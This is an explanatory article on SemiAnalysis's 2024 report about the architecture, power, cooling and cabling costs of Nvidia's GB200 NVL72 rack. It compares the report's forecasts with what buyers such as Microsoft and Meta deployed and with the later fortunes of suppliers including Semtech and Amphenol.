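# SemiAnalysis's 2024 report on the supply chain and cost of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack

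## What is the GB200 rack, and what did SemiAnalysis publish about it?

The GB200 NVL72 is a computer for training and running large AI models. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced it in March 2024. It fills a rack, a steel cabinet about 2.2 metres tall, and contains 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Nvidia's previous generation of servers linked eight GPUs over its fastest connections, and those eight came in one box that a customer could slide into an ordinary rack. The GB200 NVL72 is sold as a complete rack, which needs cabling, plumbing and power equipment that a single server did not, so the firms that make those things became part of the AI supply chain.

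On 17 July 2024, before Nvidia had shipped the rack in volume, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, a long article on the rack's parts, their costs and their suppliers. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) argued that although Nvidia presents one standard rack, customers would deploy dozens of variants with different trade-offs and suppliers.

### From the chip to the rack

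Blackwell is Nvidia's 2024 generation of GPUs. Each one consists of two pieces of silicon, both about as large as a chip-making machine can print in one exposure, with up to 192 gigabytes of fast memory beside them, according to Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*. A GPU needs a central processor (CPU) to run the operating system, load the data and hand out the work, and Nvidia's own CPU is called Grace. "GB200" means one Grace CPU and two Blackwell GPUs together, and the standard circuit board that carries the three chips is codenamed Bianca. Nvidia also stacks network interface cards (NICs), which connect the GPUs to the network outside the rack, on top of this board. One cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, can then cool all of these chips.

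Each compute tray is a flat drawer one rack unit (1U, or about 4.5 centimetres) tall. It holds two Bianca boards, which gives it two CPUs and four GPUs. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the DGX GB200, the version that Nvidia sells under its own brand, also lists four NICs for traffic to GPUs in other racks, two more network processors for storage and management, and a set of solid-state drives. Each tray runs its own operating system. The rack has 18 of these trays, for a total of 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs.

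NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, joins the rack's 18 separate computers into one large one, with NVSwitch chips routing the traffic. The switch chips sit two to a tray in nine trays of their own. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a conference talk by an Nvidia mechanical engineer, shows these nine trays in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays above them and eight below. Each GPU has 18 NVLink connections and each switch chip has 72 ports, so each of the rack's 72 GPUs can connect directly to all 18 switch chips. Data from any GPU therefore reaches any other by passing through a single switch chip.

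These links run through the backplane, a block of connectors and more than 5,000 copper cables that Nvidia mounts at the back of the rack in four cartridges. A thick copper bar called the busbar also runs up the back and carries direct current at about 50 volts from the power shelves to the trays. Vertical pipes there, called manifolds, bring coolant to the trays and take it away.

### Why 72 GPUs needed a new design

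The largest AI models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers split each model across many. Nvidia (2024), in a post announcing that it was opening the rack design to other manufacturers, explained the cost of doing so. In one common method of splitting, the GPUs have to exchange their partial results at every layer of the network before any of them can go on. While they wait for each other they do nothing. A larger group of GPUs with faster links wastes less of this time, and Nvidia enlarged the group from 8 to 72 while doubling the speed of each GPU's connection from 900 gigabytes per second to 1.8 terabytes per second. (Those figures add both directions together. Patel and colleagues mostly count one direction and so write 450 and 900 gigabytes per second for the same links.)

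In the previous generation, Nvidia put eight GPUs and four switch chips on one circuit board, and signals between them travelled through copper lines printed in the board. Seventy-two GPUs are too many for any single board, so the GPUs and switches sit in different trays, connected by either copper cables or optical fibre. Nvidia chose copper, which only works over short distances at these speeds, so it had to pack the GPUs close together. This concentrated about 120 kilowatts of heat in one rack, compared with roughly 40 for the densest air-cooled racks of the previous generation. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so the rack needs liquid cooling.

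This density led to the mechanical changes. The trays connect automatically to the backplane and coolant pipes as they slide in. Nvidia says the combined force of these connections is 6,000 pounds, or about 2.7 tonnes, and it added more than 100 pounds of steel to the frame to withstand it. It also designed a deeper busbar that carries 1,400 amps, twice the existing standard.

Each change moved money between suppliers. For example, earlier servers had Broadcom switch chips between the CPU and the GPUs, but Nvidia's standard GB200 board omits them because the CPU and GPUs now sit side by side. The rack also created demand for backplane connectors, cold plates, manifolds and leak-proof couplings. Nvidia's post lists more than 40 companies that were building power, cooling and mechanical equipment around the Blackwell racks, including the connector makers Amphenol and Molex and the cooling specialists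 Boyd and CoolIT.

### The four versions

Patel and colleagues list four main versions of the rack. All four join 72 GPUs into one NVLink group, but they differ in the number of racks they use, the type of CPU and the ratio of CPUs to GPUs.

| Version | Racks | Compute trays and boards | CPUs | GPUs | NVSwitch chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1 | 18 trays of 1U, two Bianca boards each | 36 Grace | 72 | 18 |
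| GB200 NVL36x2 | 2 | 18 trays of 2U, two Bianca boards each | 36 Grace | 72 | 36 |
| GB200 NVL36x2 (Ariel) | 2 | Ariel boards, one CPU and one GPU each | 72 Grace | 72 | 36 |
| B200 NVL72 or NVL36x2 (Miranda) | 1 or 2 | Two CPUs and four GPUs per tray | 36 x86 | 72 | Not stated |

NVL36x2 splits the same 72 GPUs evenly between two neighbouring racks, for datacentres that cannot power or cool them all in one. Its compute trays are twice as tall as NVL72's. Nvidia's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* gives the same layout, with nine double-height compute trays and nine switch trays per rack. The pair needs twice as many switch chips as NVL72 because each chip uses only half its bandwidth, instead of all of it, for the GPUs in its own rack. The other half goes to the front of the tray, where cables run to the other rack. A message to a GPU in the other rack passes through two switch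 chips. Patel and colleagues judged the added delay unnoticeable in training and almost unnoticeable when a model is answering users.

The Ariel board has one Grace CPU for each Blackwell GPU, and Patel and colleagues expected Meta to be its main user. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose what people see in their feeds, keep enormous lookup tables in CPU memory, so they need more CPU power and memory per GPU than a chatbot does. A year later, Arnold and Bowman (2025) described a Meta system with the same ratio in *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, though they do not call it Ariel. It has 72 Grace CPUs and 72 Blackwell GPUs across two racks. Doubling the number of CPUs doubled the CPU memory, from 17.3 to 34.6 terabytes.

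Miranda, which Patel and colleagues expected in the second quarter of 2025, replaces Grace with x86 processors, the kind Intel and AMD make. Strictly speaking, it is not a GB200, since the "G" stands for Grace. The x86 version would cost less to buy, but it would lack Grace's 900-gigabyte-per-second link to the GPUs and the ability to shift power between CPU and GPU as the workload changes. SemiAnalysis's March 2024 article used the same codename for a different product, which was GPU-only and had faster networking.

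Customers can swap parts within each of the four versions, which is why there are dozens of different racks. The hyperscalers, the largest datacentre operators such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, do this most. One swap tends to force others. Patel and colleagues expected Amazon, for example, to use its own NICs instead of Nvidia's for traffic between racks. Nvidia's standard cold plate would then no longer fit, and the new cards would need their own airflow. That would require the taller 2U tray, which rules out NVL72. Amazon would also have to add a separate switch chip to replace the one built into Nvidia's NICs.

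### What the article covers, and how much of it is free

The article's six authors, as listed in SemiAnalysis's *Archive*, are SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, Wega Chu, Chaolien Tseng, Myron Xie, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros and Daniel Nishball. They promised unit volumes, suppliers' market shares and costs for more than 50 components. The "BOM" in the article's full title stands for bill of materials, a list of a product's parts with their quantities and costs.

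Only the first part is free. The paywall comes after the section on networking.

| Topic in the contents list | What it covers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Rack versions | The four versions above | Free |
| Power budget | Estimated power draw of trays and racks | Free |
| Compute tray | Boards, connectors and internal cables | Free |
| Networking | NVLink, links between racks, optical parts | Free |
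| Hyperscaler customisation | Parts that large customers replace | Partly free |
| Circuit boards | Boards, chip substrates and laminates | Paid |
| Liquid cooling | Ways to remove heat, datacentre redesign, competing suppliers | Paid |
| Power delivery | Busbar, voltage regulators, distribution boards | Paid |
| Management and mechanical parts | Control chips, chassis, rails | Paid |
| OEM and ODM mapping | Which firms assemble the racks | Paid |

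The OEMs in the last row are original equipment manufacturers, such as Dell, which sell servers under their own brands. ODMs, or original design manufacturers, design and assemble servers that other firms sell under their names or that cloud companies buy directly from the ODM. Thermal design power (TDP), used in the power section, is the sustained power draw that the cooling has to handle. Patel and colleagues estimate it at 6.3 kilowatts for one compute tray.

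In the free part of the article, the detailed power and cost tables are images, and the text repeats only some of their figures. Most of the dollar amounts in the text are for cables, connectors and the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The text gives no price for a GPU or a Bianca board and no total for the rack, so readers cannot use it to work out any component's share of the total cost. Patel and colleagues also state their main forecast, about which version customers would buy, in the free part. They give the limits of existing datacentres as the reason but leave the detailed case to the paid section on cooling.

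### A newsletter that sells spreadsheets

Even paying subscribers did not get the connector makers' market shares, or the suppliers and prices of several chips. For those, Patel and colleagues refer readers to a separate product, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 & GB200A Component & Supply Chain Model*, which lists the price, quantity and suppliers of each part in each version of the rack. It cost $10,000, or less for buyers who also subscribed to the firm's AI Accelerator Model, which forecasts quarterly shipments of each version. According to the sales page, clients with both can multiply parts per rack by racks shipped to get the size of the market for each part.

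The archive dates the model's page to 16 July 2024, the day before the article, but SemiAnalysis must have revised the page later because its title includes the GB200A. On 4 August, SemiAnalysis reported that the GB200A was one of several systems Nvidia had not previously planned and was rushing to create after technical problems with Blackwell. The parts list on the page may therefore differ from the one sold in July.

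SemiAnalysis today describes three lines of business, a newsletter, models and consulting, and says that each feeds the others. The newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers. The paying clients include investors, and the free text of the GB200 article addresses their concerns directly. It discusses how many traders were betting against the shares of Astera Labs, a chip company, and attacks an estimate of cabling costs that was circulating among investors. The firm has used the same method since. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, announced a new $10,000 model for Nvidia's next rack in the same article that described the rack, and told readers that vendors' shares of the subcomponents would decide which of them won or lost. The sales page for that model, SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*, lists "Investors & strategists" first among its buyers.

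According to SemiAnalysis's *Compliance Polices*, staff need approval for every personal trade, the firm restricts trading in hundreds of chip and AI stocks, and it issues no buy or sell ratings. A qualified supervisor reviews its research for institutional investors before publication, but not its newsletter. The page is undated, so it does not prove that these rules applied in July 2024.

The article was therefore also an advertisement, but that alone is no reason to discard its numbers. SemiAnalysis hopes to sell the same clients another model for the next rack, so it has a lot to lose if this one is wrong. It also does not appear to write to please Nvidia. Patel told The Information that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published some of its plans early. The commercial interest is more likely to affect what the article emphasizes. Clients pay SemiAnalysis to explain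 the supply chain, so the firm benefits when that chain looks complicated and fast-changing, which is a reason for caution about the article's language of upheaval, winners and losers.

Outsiders can check the article's description of the rack against Nvidia's own documents, which confirm it down to the number of trays and switch chips. Nvidia's hardware guide has no prices, however, and SemiAnalysis's model can't independently support the article because both come from the same firm. Outsiders can check the free cost figures only against the arithmetic that Patel and colleagues show and whatever suppliers and customers have published since.

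## How much power and cooling does a rack need, and which version did buyers choose?

Nearly all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat, so an operator has to supply the power and remove the heat. The free part of SemiAnalysis's article contains enough figures to rebuild its estimate for both main versions of the GB200 rack.

### The power budget

Patel and colleagues put each Bianca board at 2,700 watts. Its two Blackwell GPUs use 1,200 watts each, which leaves about 300 watts for the Grace CPU and the rest of the board. The two boards in a compute tray need 5.4 kilowatts, and fans and other parts bring the tray's thermal design power (TDP) to 6.3 kilowatts. Eighteen trays therefore account for 113.4 of the NVL72 rack's 123.6 kilowatts. The remaining 10.2 kilowatts cover the nine switch trays and the losses in converting the building's alternating current to direct current.

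The free text does not divide up that remainder, but it does put an NVL72 switch tray at 170 watts less than an NVL36x2 one, which also has to drive cables to the neighbouring rack. With a conversion loss of 4%, the figure Meta uses for its own racks, the budget works out like this:

| Kilowatts | NVL72 | NVL36x2 (both racks) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 compute trays at 6.3 | 113.4 | 113.4 |
| Switch trays (inferred) | 9 × 0.58 = 5.3 | 18 × 0.75 = 13.6 |
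| Conversion losses (assumed 4%) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Total | 123.6 | 132.3 |

The right-hand total matches the 132 kilowatts that Patel and colleagues give for the pair of racks, or about 66 per rack, so the split is probably close to theirs. The switch tray figure is the least certain. Meta's engineers allow 580 watts for each of a tray's two switch chips, which would bring NVL72 to about 129 kilowatts.

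Other published figures range from slightly below SemiAnalysis's estimate to well above it. Nvidia gives a round figure of 120 kilowatts. The server maker Supermicro listed an operating power of 125 to 135 kilowatts in a February 2025 datasheet. The research firm TrendForce put the TDP at 140 kilowatts in *GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization* (2024). Supermicro's datasheet also lists 132 kilowatts, but this is the capacity of the power shelves, not the rack's consumption. The rack has eight 33-kilowatt shelves, four of which are backups.

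### What Meta set aside

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures from a buyer. It describes how Meta planned the power for about 83,000 GB200 GPUs on a 150-megawatt site. Meta put 36 GPUs in each rack and joined the racks in pairs, so its figures are best compared with those for NVL36x2.

| Basis | kW per rack | kW per pair |
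|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, NVL36x2 | 66 | 132 |
| Meta, maximum | 72.1 | 144.2 |
| Meta, budget at 1,200 W per GPU | 56.2 | 112.4 |
| Meta, budget at 960 W per GPU | 49.6 | 99.2 |

Meta presumably based its maximum on GPUs drawing their full 1,200 watts, since the listed parts could not add up to 72 kilowatts at 960 watts per GPU. Its maximum also covers 36 CPUs per rack, while an ordinary NVL36x2 rack has 18. Without the extra 18, the maximum falls to about 70 kilowatts if each CPU and its memory draw the 100 watts that Meta budgets, or to 66.5 kilowatts if they draw the 300 watts that SemiAnalysis's power figure for the board leaves for them. Meta's racks also have twice the usual number of network cards for traffic between racks, and Meta keeps the cards' power draw confidential. SemiAnalysis's 66 kilowatts is therefore a good estimate of the maximum.

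The budgets are lower partly because Meta takes roughly 10% off the total, on the assumption that the parts of a rack will almost never all peak together. Meta also deliberately runs the GPUs below their maximum power. In its simulations, cutting a GPU's power by 16.7%, from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, reduced performance by only 5%. On a site with a fixed supply, the power saved can run more GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that 150 megawatts would support 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts or 86,000 at 960, and that the larger group would do around 11% more work. Once the racks were running, Meta found that the power supplies' consumption readings were too high, and it raised the GPU power limit to 1,020 watts.

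So an operator could plan for about a quarter less than the 132 kilowatts. The same reduction would bring an NVL72 down to around 93 kilowatts, still more than twice what the densest air-cooled racks needed.

### Two ways to remove the heat

Patel and colleagues compare the two cooling methods only in the paid part of their article. Both methods start the same way. A pump pushes coolant through the rack's manifolds and into the cold plates on top of the chips. The coolant picks up heat there and flows out to a heat exchanger, and what happens after that depends on the building.

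In liquid-to-liquid cooling, the heat exchanger is inside a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet that also contains the pumps. Hot coolant flows on one side of thin metal walls and the building's water flows on the other, so heat passes between the two liquids without them mixing. The water carries the heat to cooling towers or chillers outside, and the coolant returns to the rack. Supermicro offered a 250-kilowatt unit that fits inside the rack and a 1.3-megawatt unit that stands in the row and can cool about ten racks.

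Liquid-to-air cooling is for buildings that have no such water supply. The hot coolant runs through a radiator in a sidecar, a cabinet next to the rack, and fans blow the room's air across the radiator. This avoids new plumbing, but the datacentre's existing air conditioning still has to remove all of the heat, and the sidecar takes up floor space that could have held computers.

In December 2024 TrendForce put the capacity of sidecars at 60 to 80 kilowatts. One sidecar could therefore cool a 66-kilowatt NVL36 rack but not a 124-kilowatt NVL72, which is a reason to split the GPUs between two racks.

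### The forecast, and what buyers did

Patel and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that most datacentres could not support 120 kilowatts in one rack, even with liquid cooling. They therefore expected most firms to deploy NVL36x2 in 2025, despite its higher power draw and the cost of its extra switches and cables. They expected NVL72 to be rare until Blackwell Ultra, the upgraded GPU that Nvidia sells in its GB300 racks. The one exception was an unnamed hyperscaler that planned to use mainly NVL72.

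Microsoft's orders suggest that the forecast was reasonable when SemiAnalysis made it. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who surveys Asian electronics suppliers, reported that Microsoft had planned to take 300 to 500 racks in the fourth quarter of 2024, most of them NVL36. Microsoft then raised the order to between 1,400 and 1,500, 70% of them NVL72, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft's demand for NVIDIA GB200 AI servers*. In September 2024, Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* also mentioned that NVL36 had attracted few orders.

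In October Kuo reported that Nvidia had stopped developing NVL36x2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA 'halting developing' of GB200 NVL36x2 AI servers (dual-rack 72 GPUs versions)* gives his reasons. Nvidia did not have enough engineers to finish two 72-GPU designs at once, and it had publicly promoted the single rack. NVL72 also saved floor space, and customers such as Microsoft preferred it. Kuo added that NVL72 tended to be faster when a model was answering users, whereas SemiAnalysis had thought the difference too small to matter. According to Zhitong Finance's *nvidia has suspended development of the dual-cabinet version GB200 (NVL36×2) AI server*, Kuo said a customer could still have a two-rack version made to order.

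By December, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast, and TrendForce expected NVL72 to make up as much as 80% of GB200 deployments in 2025. *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) listed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave as deploying NVL72. It named only Amazon as having to use NVL36, because Amazon's own network cards did not fit the denser rack.

Nobody has published a count that separates one-rack from two-rack systems, and Nvidia has given only overall weekly rates. On its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in May 2025, Nvidia said major hyperscalers were "each deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks" a week, or 72,000 GPUs. The word "each" is probably a slip, because on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), three months later, Nvidia put total production at about 1,000 racks a week, and CIO Dive had already read the May number as the total for all large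 cloud providers. The label "NVL72" doesn't identify the version either, since Meta applies it to a system that fills two racks, and Amazon advertises a service that customers can rent in blocks of 36 GPUs as "accelerated by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72".

Even so, the forecast was wrong for most large buyers, and SemiAnalysis's own list is the best evidence of that. The forecast correctly assumed that most existing buildings could not cool such a rack, but the buyers with the most money changed the buildings or the cooling equipment instead of choosing a less dense rack. By February 2025 Supermicro was offering liquid-to-air units of 180 and 240 kilowatts, about three times the capacity that TrendForce had described two months earlier. According to TrendForce research that GMT8 Press republished in *AI data centers will implement large-scale adoption of liquid cooling technology* (2025), the share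 of AI datacentre capacity with liquid cooling was set to rise from 14% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

### Does the production delay excuse the forecast?

Two and a half weeks after the July article, SemiAnalysis published *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), which reported a problem with the way TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, packages Blackwell GPUs. Small silicon bridges connect the two halves of each GPU and sit in a base made of a different material. The materials expand by different amounts as they warm up, which can warp the package. Patel and colleagues passed on rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the GPU's top wiring layers, and blamed this for most of a delay of several months. TSMC also had too little capacity for the new packaging method. The corrected GPUs were due to enter mass production in late October, according to Tom's Hardware's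 *Nvidia reportedly cancels development of dual-rack 72 GPU GB200*.

TrendForce then moved its expected peak for GB200 rack shipments to the second and third quarters of 2025. Nvidia had sent customers GB300 samples by May and was in full production by August, so GB200 had only a short run before Blackwell Ultra arrived. The delay also weakened the case for NVL36x2, which SemiAnalysis had called the "time to market solution", meaning that customers could install it sooner. That advantage mattered less while there were no GPUs to install. The delay also gave operators several more months to prepare their buildings.

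This only partly excuses the wrong forecast. Patel and colleagues had said that most firms would deploy NVL36x2 in 2025, and GB200 shipped in volume that year. In March 2025, TrendForce still expected GB200 to be the mainstream product for the year, with GB300 racks increasing only in the fourth quarter (*NVIDIA Plans to Launch GB300 in 2Q25*, 2025). NVL72 was already common before Blackwell Ultra. It has stayed the standard since, and TrendForce expects GB300 racks to lead Nvidia's shipments in 2026 (*NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates*, 2026).

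### Meta's two racks

Meta came closest to doing what SemiAnalysis had predicted. Its Catalina system matches the Ariel version, which spans two racks and has one CPU for each GPU. The cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe contains about 1,150 of these pairs of racks. It is in one of Meta's traditional datacentres, which has no cooling water for the racks. A standard NVL72 would have been a poor fit, both because of the cooling and because Meta's strengthened rack can supply at most 93.5 kilowatts, according to Arnold and Bowman.

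SemiAnalysis was wrong about why Meta would want this layout, though. Patel and colleagues expected Meta to use Ariel only for its largest recommendation systems and to buy ordinary NVL36x2 racks for generative AI, where so many CPUs would waste money and power. But Meta planned this cluster around training large generative models. Ardestani and colleagues say Meta chose the design mainly because of the network. Meta wanted 100 gigabytes per second between each GPU and the other racks, twice what Nvidia's standard design provides. That takes two network cards per GPU, and a Grace CPU does not have enough connections to serve two GPUs at that rate, so Meta also had to double the number of CPUs.

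The paper covers one cluster, so Meta may have bought ordinary racks for other sites. For this cluster, SemiAnalysis correctly predicted the number of racks and the ratio of CPUs to GPUs, but not what Meta would use the racks for.

### What happened to Miranda?

There is no sign that Miranda, the x86 version due in the second quarter of 2025, ever shipped. In October 2024, Tom's Hardware wrote that the form of any x86 Blackwell system was still unknown. The x86 systems that later appeared were conventional servers. Amazon's P6-B200, for example, is air-cooled and combines eight Blackwell GPUs with Intel processors, according to insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell*. TrendForce's August 2026 forecast for NVL72 racks covers only the GB and VR families, both of which use Nvidia's own CPUs.

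### Fitting dense racks into old buildings

At sites without cooling water, Meta used a form of liquid-to-air cooling that it calls air-assisted liquid cooling. Each compute rack has two cooling racks beside it, so 72 GPUs, which fill two compute racks, take up six racks of floor space. The cooling racks add about 3% to the servers' power use. Meta designed Catalina to work both at these sites and at its newer sites with water cooling.

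Microsoft made a similar trade with its first GB200 system, which it showed in October 2024. Computing equipment took up only a third of the installation, and a cooling cabinet took up the rest, according to TechPowerUp. Kuo reported that Microsoft would put its first racks in cool places such as Washington state, Quebec City and Helsinki, because it had not had time to perfect the cooling.

Kuo also said a sidecar for NVL72 was hard to design. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* reports his view that the sidecar had to keep a temperature difference steady at 5 to 10°C, probably the difference between the coolant it returns and the air it draws in. If the rack's peak power went too far above its TDP, it might need a second sidecar, and the single rack would then lose its floor-space advantage.

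Amazon developed the In-Row Heat Exchanger to bring liquid cooling to existing halls. In July 2025, it told insideHPC that its GB200 systems could go into both new and existing datacentres, with liquid cooling for the GPUs and air cooling for the network and storage equipment in the same building.

### Leaks and overheating

Reports of faults began before the racks shipped. In August 2024 Patel and colleagues mentioned overheating and water leaking from the quick disconnects, the couplings that let a technician remove a tray without draining the system, but they considered most of these problems minor compared with the packaging fault. In November The Information reported more overheating. By December the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times had also reported that too many of the cable cartridges for the backplane were failing their tests, according to TrendForce's *Production Hurdles for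 GB200 Spark Rumors of Microsoft Cutting Orders* (2024). The newspaper's sources thought this could delay mass production until March 2025, and said that Microsoft had cut its orders by 40% and moved some of them to GB300.

Mobile Europe's *NVIDIA's biggest customers delaying orders of Blackwell AI racks* cited reports in the new year that Amazon, Google and Meta had also cut orders. Some analysts halved their 2025 shipment forecasts, but the manufacturers Foxconn and Quanta said shipments were on schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*.

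The manufacturers turned out to be closer to the truth. In May 2025 DIGITIMES reported that factories were producing fewer faulty racks, deliveries were speeding up and the racks were generally available. None of these accounts describes a specific repair to the couplings or the cartridges, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from new designs and how much from practice on the production line.

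Meta designed Catalina on the assumption that some racks would leak. Arnold and Bowman describe sensors at the cold plates and couplings, in the bottom of each tray, in a drip pan under the rack, in the cooling racks and on the floor. A controller in each rack reads them and matches its response to the size of the leak. If the leak is small, the controller only sends a report, and staff can replace the tray later. If a tray leaks badly, the controller puts it on standby and stops the coolant. If the leak is at rack level, it also cuts the main power. Meta redesigned the tray's power board so that the fans, the management chip and one network card can keep running after the main power goes off, so engineers can still reach the machine remotely.

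## What did the report say the cabling costs, and has that held up?

SemiAnalysis's main argument about cost is that Nvidia saved a lot of money by connecting the rack's GPUs with copper instead of optical fibre. The free part of the report includes most of the arithmetic.

### Counting the cables

At eight bits to a byte, a Blackwell GPU's 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth is 7,200 gigabits per second each way. The signals travel over differential pairs, which are two wires carrying equal and opposite versions of the same signal. One pair carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction. The count then follows:

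- 7,200 ÷ 200 = 36 pairs for sending
- 36 × 2 = 72 pairs per GPU, for sending and receiving
- 72 × 72 GPUs = 5,184 pairs per rack

Each backplane cable holds one pair, so Patel and colleagues count 5,184 cables. Counting from the switch trays gives the same total, since each of the nine trays has four backplane connectors with 144 pairs apiece (9 × 4 × 144 = 5,184).

A signal leaves the GPU through a 72-pair connector at the back of the compute tray. This plugs into a matching connector on the backplane, where a cable carries the signal to the switch tray. The signal then passes through one of the 144-pair connectors and into a flyover cable, which runs above the circuit board to the NVSwitch chip. The chip sends the data back across the backplane to the GPU that needs it. Nvidia used flyover cables because 576 pairs enter each switch tray in a small area, where copper lines printed in the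 board would interfere with each other. Printed lines also lose more of the signal than cables do.

Patel and colleagues say most of the cabling cost is in the connectors and the work of attaching them, rather than in the wire. Inside a connector, dozens of wire pairs sit close together, and a signal that leaks from one pair to another, called crosstalk, can make the receiver misread the data. Preventing this adds cost because the connector has to keep the pairs apart and the manufacturer has to attach both ends of every cable precisely.

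### What optical links would have cost

An optical version would need a transceiver at each end of every fibre link. The rack's 72 GPUs together send 518,400 gigabits per second. One of the fastest transceivers of the time could carry 1,600 gigabits per second, so the GPU end would need 324 and the switch end another 324. The total of 648 matches the figure Patel and colleagues use.

At about 30 watts each, the transceivers would draw 19.4 kilowatts, close to Nvidia's own figure of 20 kilowatts. They would add about 16% to the rack's power draw. At about $850 each, they would cost Nvidia $550,800.

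Patel and colleagues then estimate what customers would pay by assuming that Nvidia keeps its 75% gross margin. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after direct costs, so at 75% the cost is a quarter of the price, and the transceivers would sell for $2.2 million. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Gross margin | Price per rack | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $550,800 | $7,650 |
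| 50% | $1,101,600 | $15,300 |
| 60% | $1,377,000 | $19,125 |
| 75% | $2,203,200 | $30,600 |

Nvidia's overall margin is an average, and the company may not earn the same margin on a part it buys as on a chip it designs. The $2.2 million is therefore best read as a high estimate. The $550,800 is more reliable because it depends only on a count and a unit price.

Optics are affordable outside the rack because those links carry much less data. The first GB200 racks had 400 gigabits per second per GPU for traffic to other racks, one-eighteenth of the NVLink bandwidth. Even so, Patel and colleagues calculated that copper cables to a switch in the same rack would save about $32,000 with Nvidia's next network cards. They still expected most customers to use optics, because the compute racks had no spare power for the switches.

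### The $3,000 dispute

Some investors had estimated that each GPU needed about $3,000 of NVLink connections, or $216,000 per rack. Patel and colleagues call this estimate "completely wrong" and illustrate it with an image credited to the investment firm Coatue.

SemiAnalysis believes the estimate of $3,000 per GPU came from retail prices. A 400-gigabit copper cable sold for $162, and a GPU's 7,200 gigabits would need 18 of them, for a total of $2,916. But the retail price includes each cable's plugs and the seller's profit, so it is a poor guide to what Nvidia pays for thousands of single-pair cables built into a cartridge.

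The free text never gives SemiAnalysis's own total, but it implies an upper limit. Patel and colleagues say that copper costs less than investors thought in both NVL72 and NVL36x2, and that it costs more than twice as much in NVL36x2 as in NVL72. If the copper in NVL36x2 costs less than $216,000, the copper in NVL72 must cost less than $108,000, or $1,500 per GPU. This limit reflects what SemiAnalysis believed, and no supplier has published a price that would confirm it.

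### Why two racks need so much more copper

NVL36x2 has the same 5,184 backplane pairs as NVL72, since each GPU still has 72 pairs. The extra copper is mostly at the front of the switch trays, where the links to the other rack come out.

Each tray has 18 sockets there, so each rack has 162, and 162 cables join them to the sockets in the neighbouring rack. These are active copper cables (ACCs), which contain a chip that boosts the signal so it can travel further. Inside the trays, each of the 324 sockets also needs a flyover cable to its switch chip. Patel and colleagues price these internal cables at more than $10,000 in total, or roughly $31 each. In the free text, they call the ACCs "extremely pricey" but give no price. The 18 additional switch chips cost extra.

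### Active copper and Semtech

Patel and colleagues concluded that the makers of cables and active-copper chips would be the "real winner" because NVL36x2 would be so common. Their prediction about the chip makers therefore depended on that rack forecast being right.

Semtech, an American chip company, makes a chip for these cables under the name CopperEdge. It had told investors to expect at least $50 million of CopperEdge sales in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January 2026. On Friday 7 February 2025, it said sales would be lower than that "due to rack architecture changes" and would not ramp up during the year, according to the filing quoted in TipRanks' *Semtech sees 2026 CopperEdge sales below floor estimate of $50M*. On Monday morning, Semtech's shares were down 31%, on course for their worst day since 1986, Seal (2025) reported for Dow Jones in *Semtech Stock Sinks After Nvidia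 Configuration Change*.

Semtech did not name the customer. Cody Acree, an analyst at the brokerage Benchmark, said it was Nvidia and that Nvidia was probably withdrawing support for a rack that used Semtech's chips. Another brokerage, Piper Sandler, also blamed a change of rack at Nvidia and cut its Semtech share price target from $75 to $55, according to Reuters' *BUZZ-Semtech drops after lowering CopperEdge forecasts*. Both accounts fit Kuo's report four months earlier that Nvidia had stopped developing NVL36x2.

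Some demand for the cables remained. Acree noted that Meta was still using the version that needed them. If Meta's paired racks follow the standard layout, the roughly 1,150 pairs in the cluster described earlier would need about 186,000 cables. On Semtech's *SMTC Q4 2025 Earnings Call* in March 2025, management said it expected weaker demand from its main customers for three to four quarters. That month, the connector maker Amphenol showed a new active cable with Semtech's chip inside, designed to join neighbouring racks.

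Semtech as a whole recovered, with record sales of $341.9 million in the quarter to July 2026, up 33% in a year (Semtech, 2026). The results do not list active copper separately, so they can't show that the 2024 prediction was right. The rise in volumes that SemiAnalysis expected Semtech to get from NVL36x2 did not happen in the year it predicted.

### Amphenol and the backplane

The prediction was more accurate for cable and connector makers. Amphenol was the first main supplier of the backplane, which both NVL72 and NVL36x2 need. Its sales of data-centre and communications equipment rose from $3.65 billion in 2024 to $8.31 billion in 2025, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Chapter 12*. This is an anonymous online source, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. It also puts these sales at 24% of Amphenol's total in 2024 and 36% in 2025, which implies that they produced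 nearly 60% of the company's sales growth.

It is unknown how much of that came from Nvidia's backplane, because the division sells many other products. But at the rate of 1,000 racks a week that Nvidia reported in mid-2025, every $10,000 of backplane spending per rack is worth $520 million a year to the suppliers.

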